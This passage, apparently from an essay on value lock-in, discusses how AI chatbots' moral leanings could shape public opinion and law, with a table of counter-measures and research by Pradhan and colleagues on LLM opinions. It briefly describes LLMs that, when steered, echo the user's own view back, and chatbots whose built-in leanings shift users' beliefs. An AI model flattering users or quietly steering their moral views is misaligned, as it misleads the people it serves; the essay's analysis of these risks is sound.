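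MacAskill's proposals depend on this kind of debate. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his hope that humanity will make as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in. His ideal is a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people could debate what is good. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), also on Crooked Timber, quotes him as saying that if some lock-in is bound to happen, people should aim for open-minded and exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be better. The post objects that he pays too little attention to individual conscience.

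When changes in belief fade, the benefits of persuasion are limited as well as the dangers. If someone returns to her old view of factory farming after a few months, the chatbot has done little for moral progress, just as it would have done little to cause lock-in. People who changed their minds because they trusted the chatbot, without weighing its reasons, could have been led just as easily in the other direction.

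Competition between chatbots also offers some protection against lock-in. In the monthly calculation, a woman who alternated between two chatbots with opposite views would swing about 9 points to either side of her usual view, but her average would stay the same. If people instead stick with the chatbot they agree with, competition will produce rival camps. That is also a problem, but a different one from the global lock-in that MacAskill describes.

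### What would weaken each step

Lock-in through persuasion requires several things to happen together, and different measures would interrupt it at different points.

| Step | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Most people consult AI systems that lean the same way | Systems with different training and values, and easy switching between them |
| Nobody outside the companies can see how the systems lean | Published specifications of the values companies train into them, and public tests of their moral advice |
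| The systems' leanings change people's opinions | Answers that give the best case for more than one view |
| The systems keep the same values for decades | Regular outside reviews, and training methods that allow for the AI's earlier influence on people |
| A temporary majority puts its view into law | A second vote after a delay, expiry dates and a realistic chance of repeal |
| A small group can block any later change | Limits on how much power one group can hold, especially over AI that enforces the law |

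Published specifications would let people see what a company intends, but outsiders would still have to check whether the AI follows them. Pradhan and colleagues compared the side an LLM picks with the advice it gives, and their method could be a starting point. They also want LLMs to disclose when their own view is shaping an answer. Disclosure would make the influence easier to see but might not weaken it much, since warnings about biased writing assistants didn't reduce the assistants' effect.

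Balanced answers would address the influence itself, and companies can train LLMs to give them, as the two LLMs that rarely gave a verdict on policy show. But someone has to decide which questions deserve balance, since an AI that argued equally strongly for and against slavery would be worse than one with a firm opinion. Following the user isn't a good substitute for balance. When Pradhan and colleagues altered the internal activity of three LLMs to suppress their disagreement with the user, two moved clearly towards the user's side, so a user would hear her own opinion back instead of the LLM's.

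The right to revise is valuable because it works even if the other safeguards fail, but status quo bias could weaken it. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but if they ask a chatbot whether to renew it, the law still has the advantage of being the existing policy. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new, and a parliament could do that in every review.

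Measures against persuasion would not stop a government that already controls the AI enforcing its laws. To prevent that, a society might want to make some things permanent, such as basic rights and free elections. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular set of values, so whoever set it up would need to be trusted not to lock in their own values.
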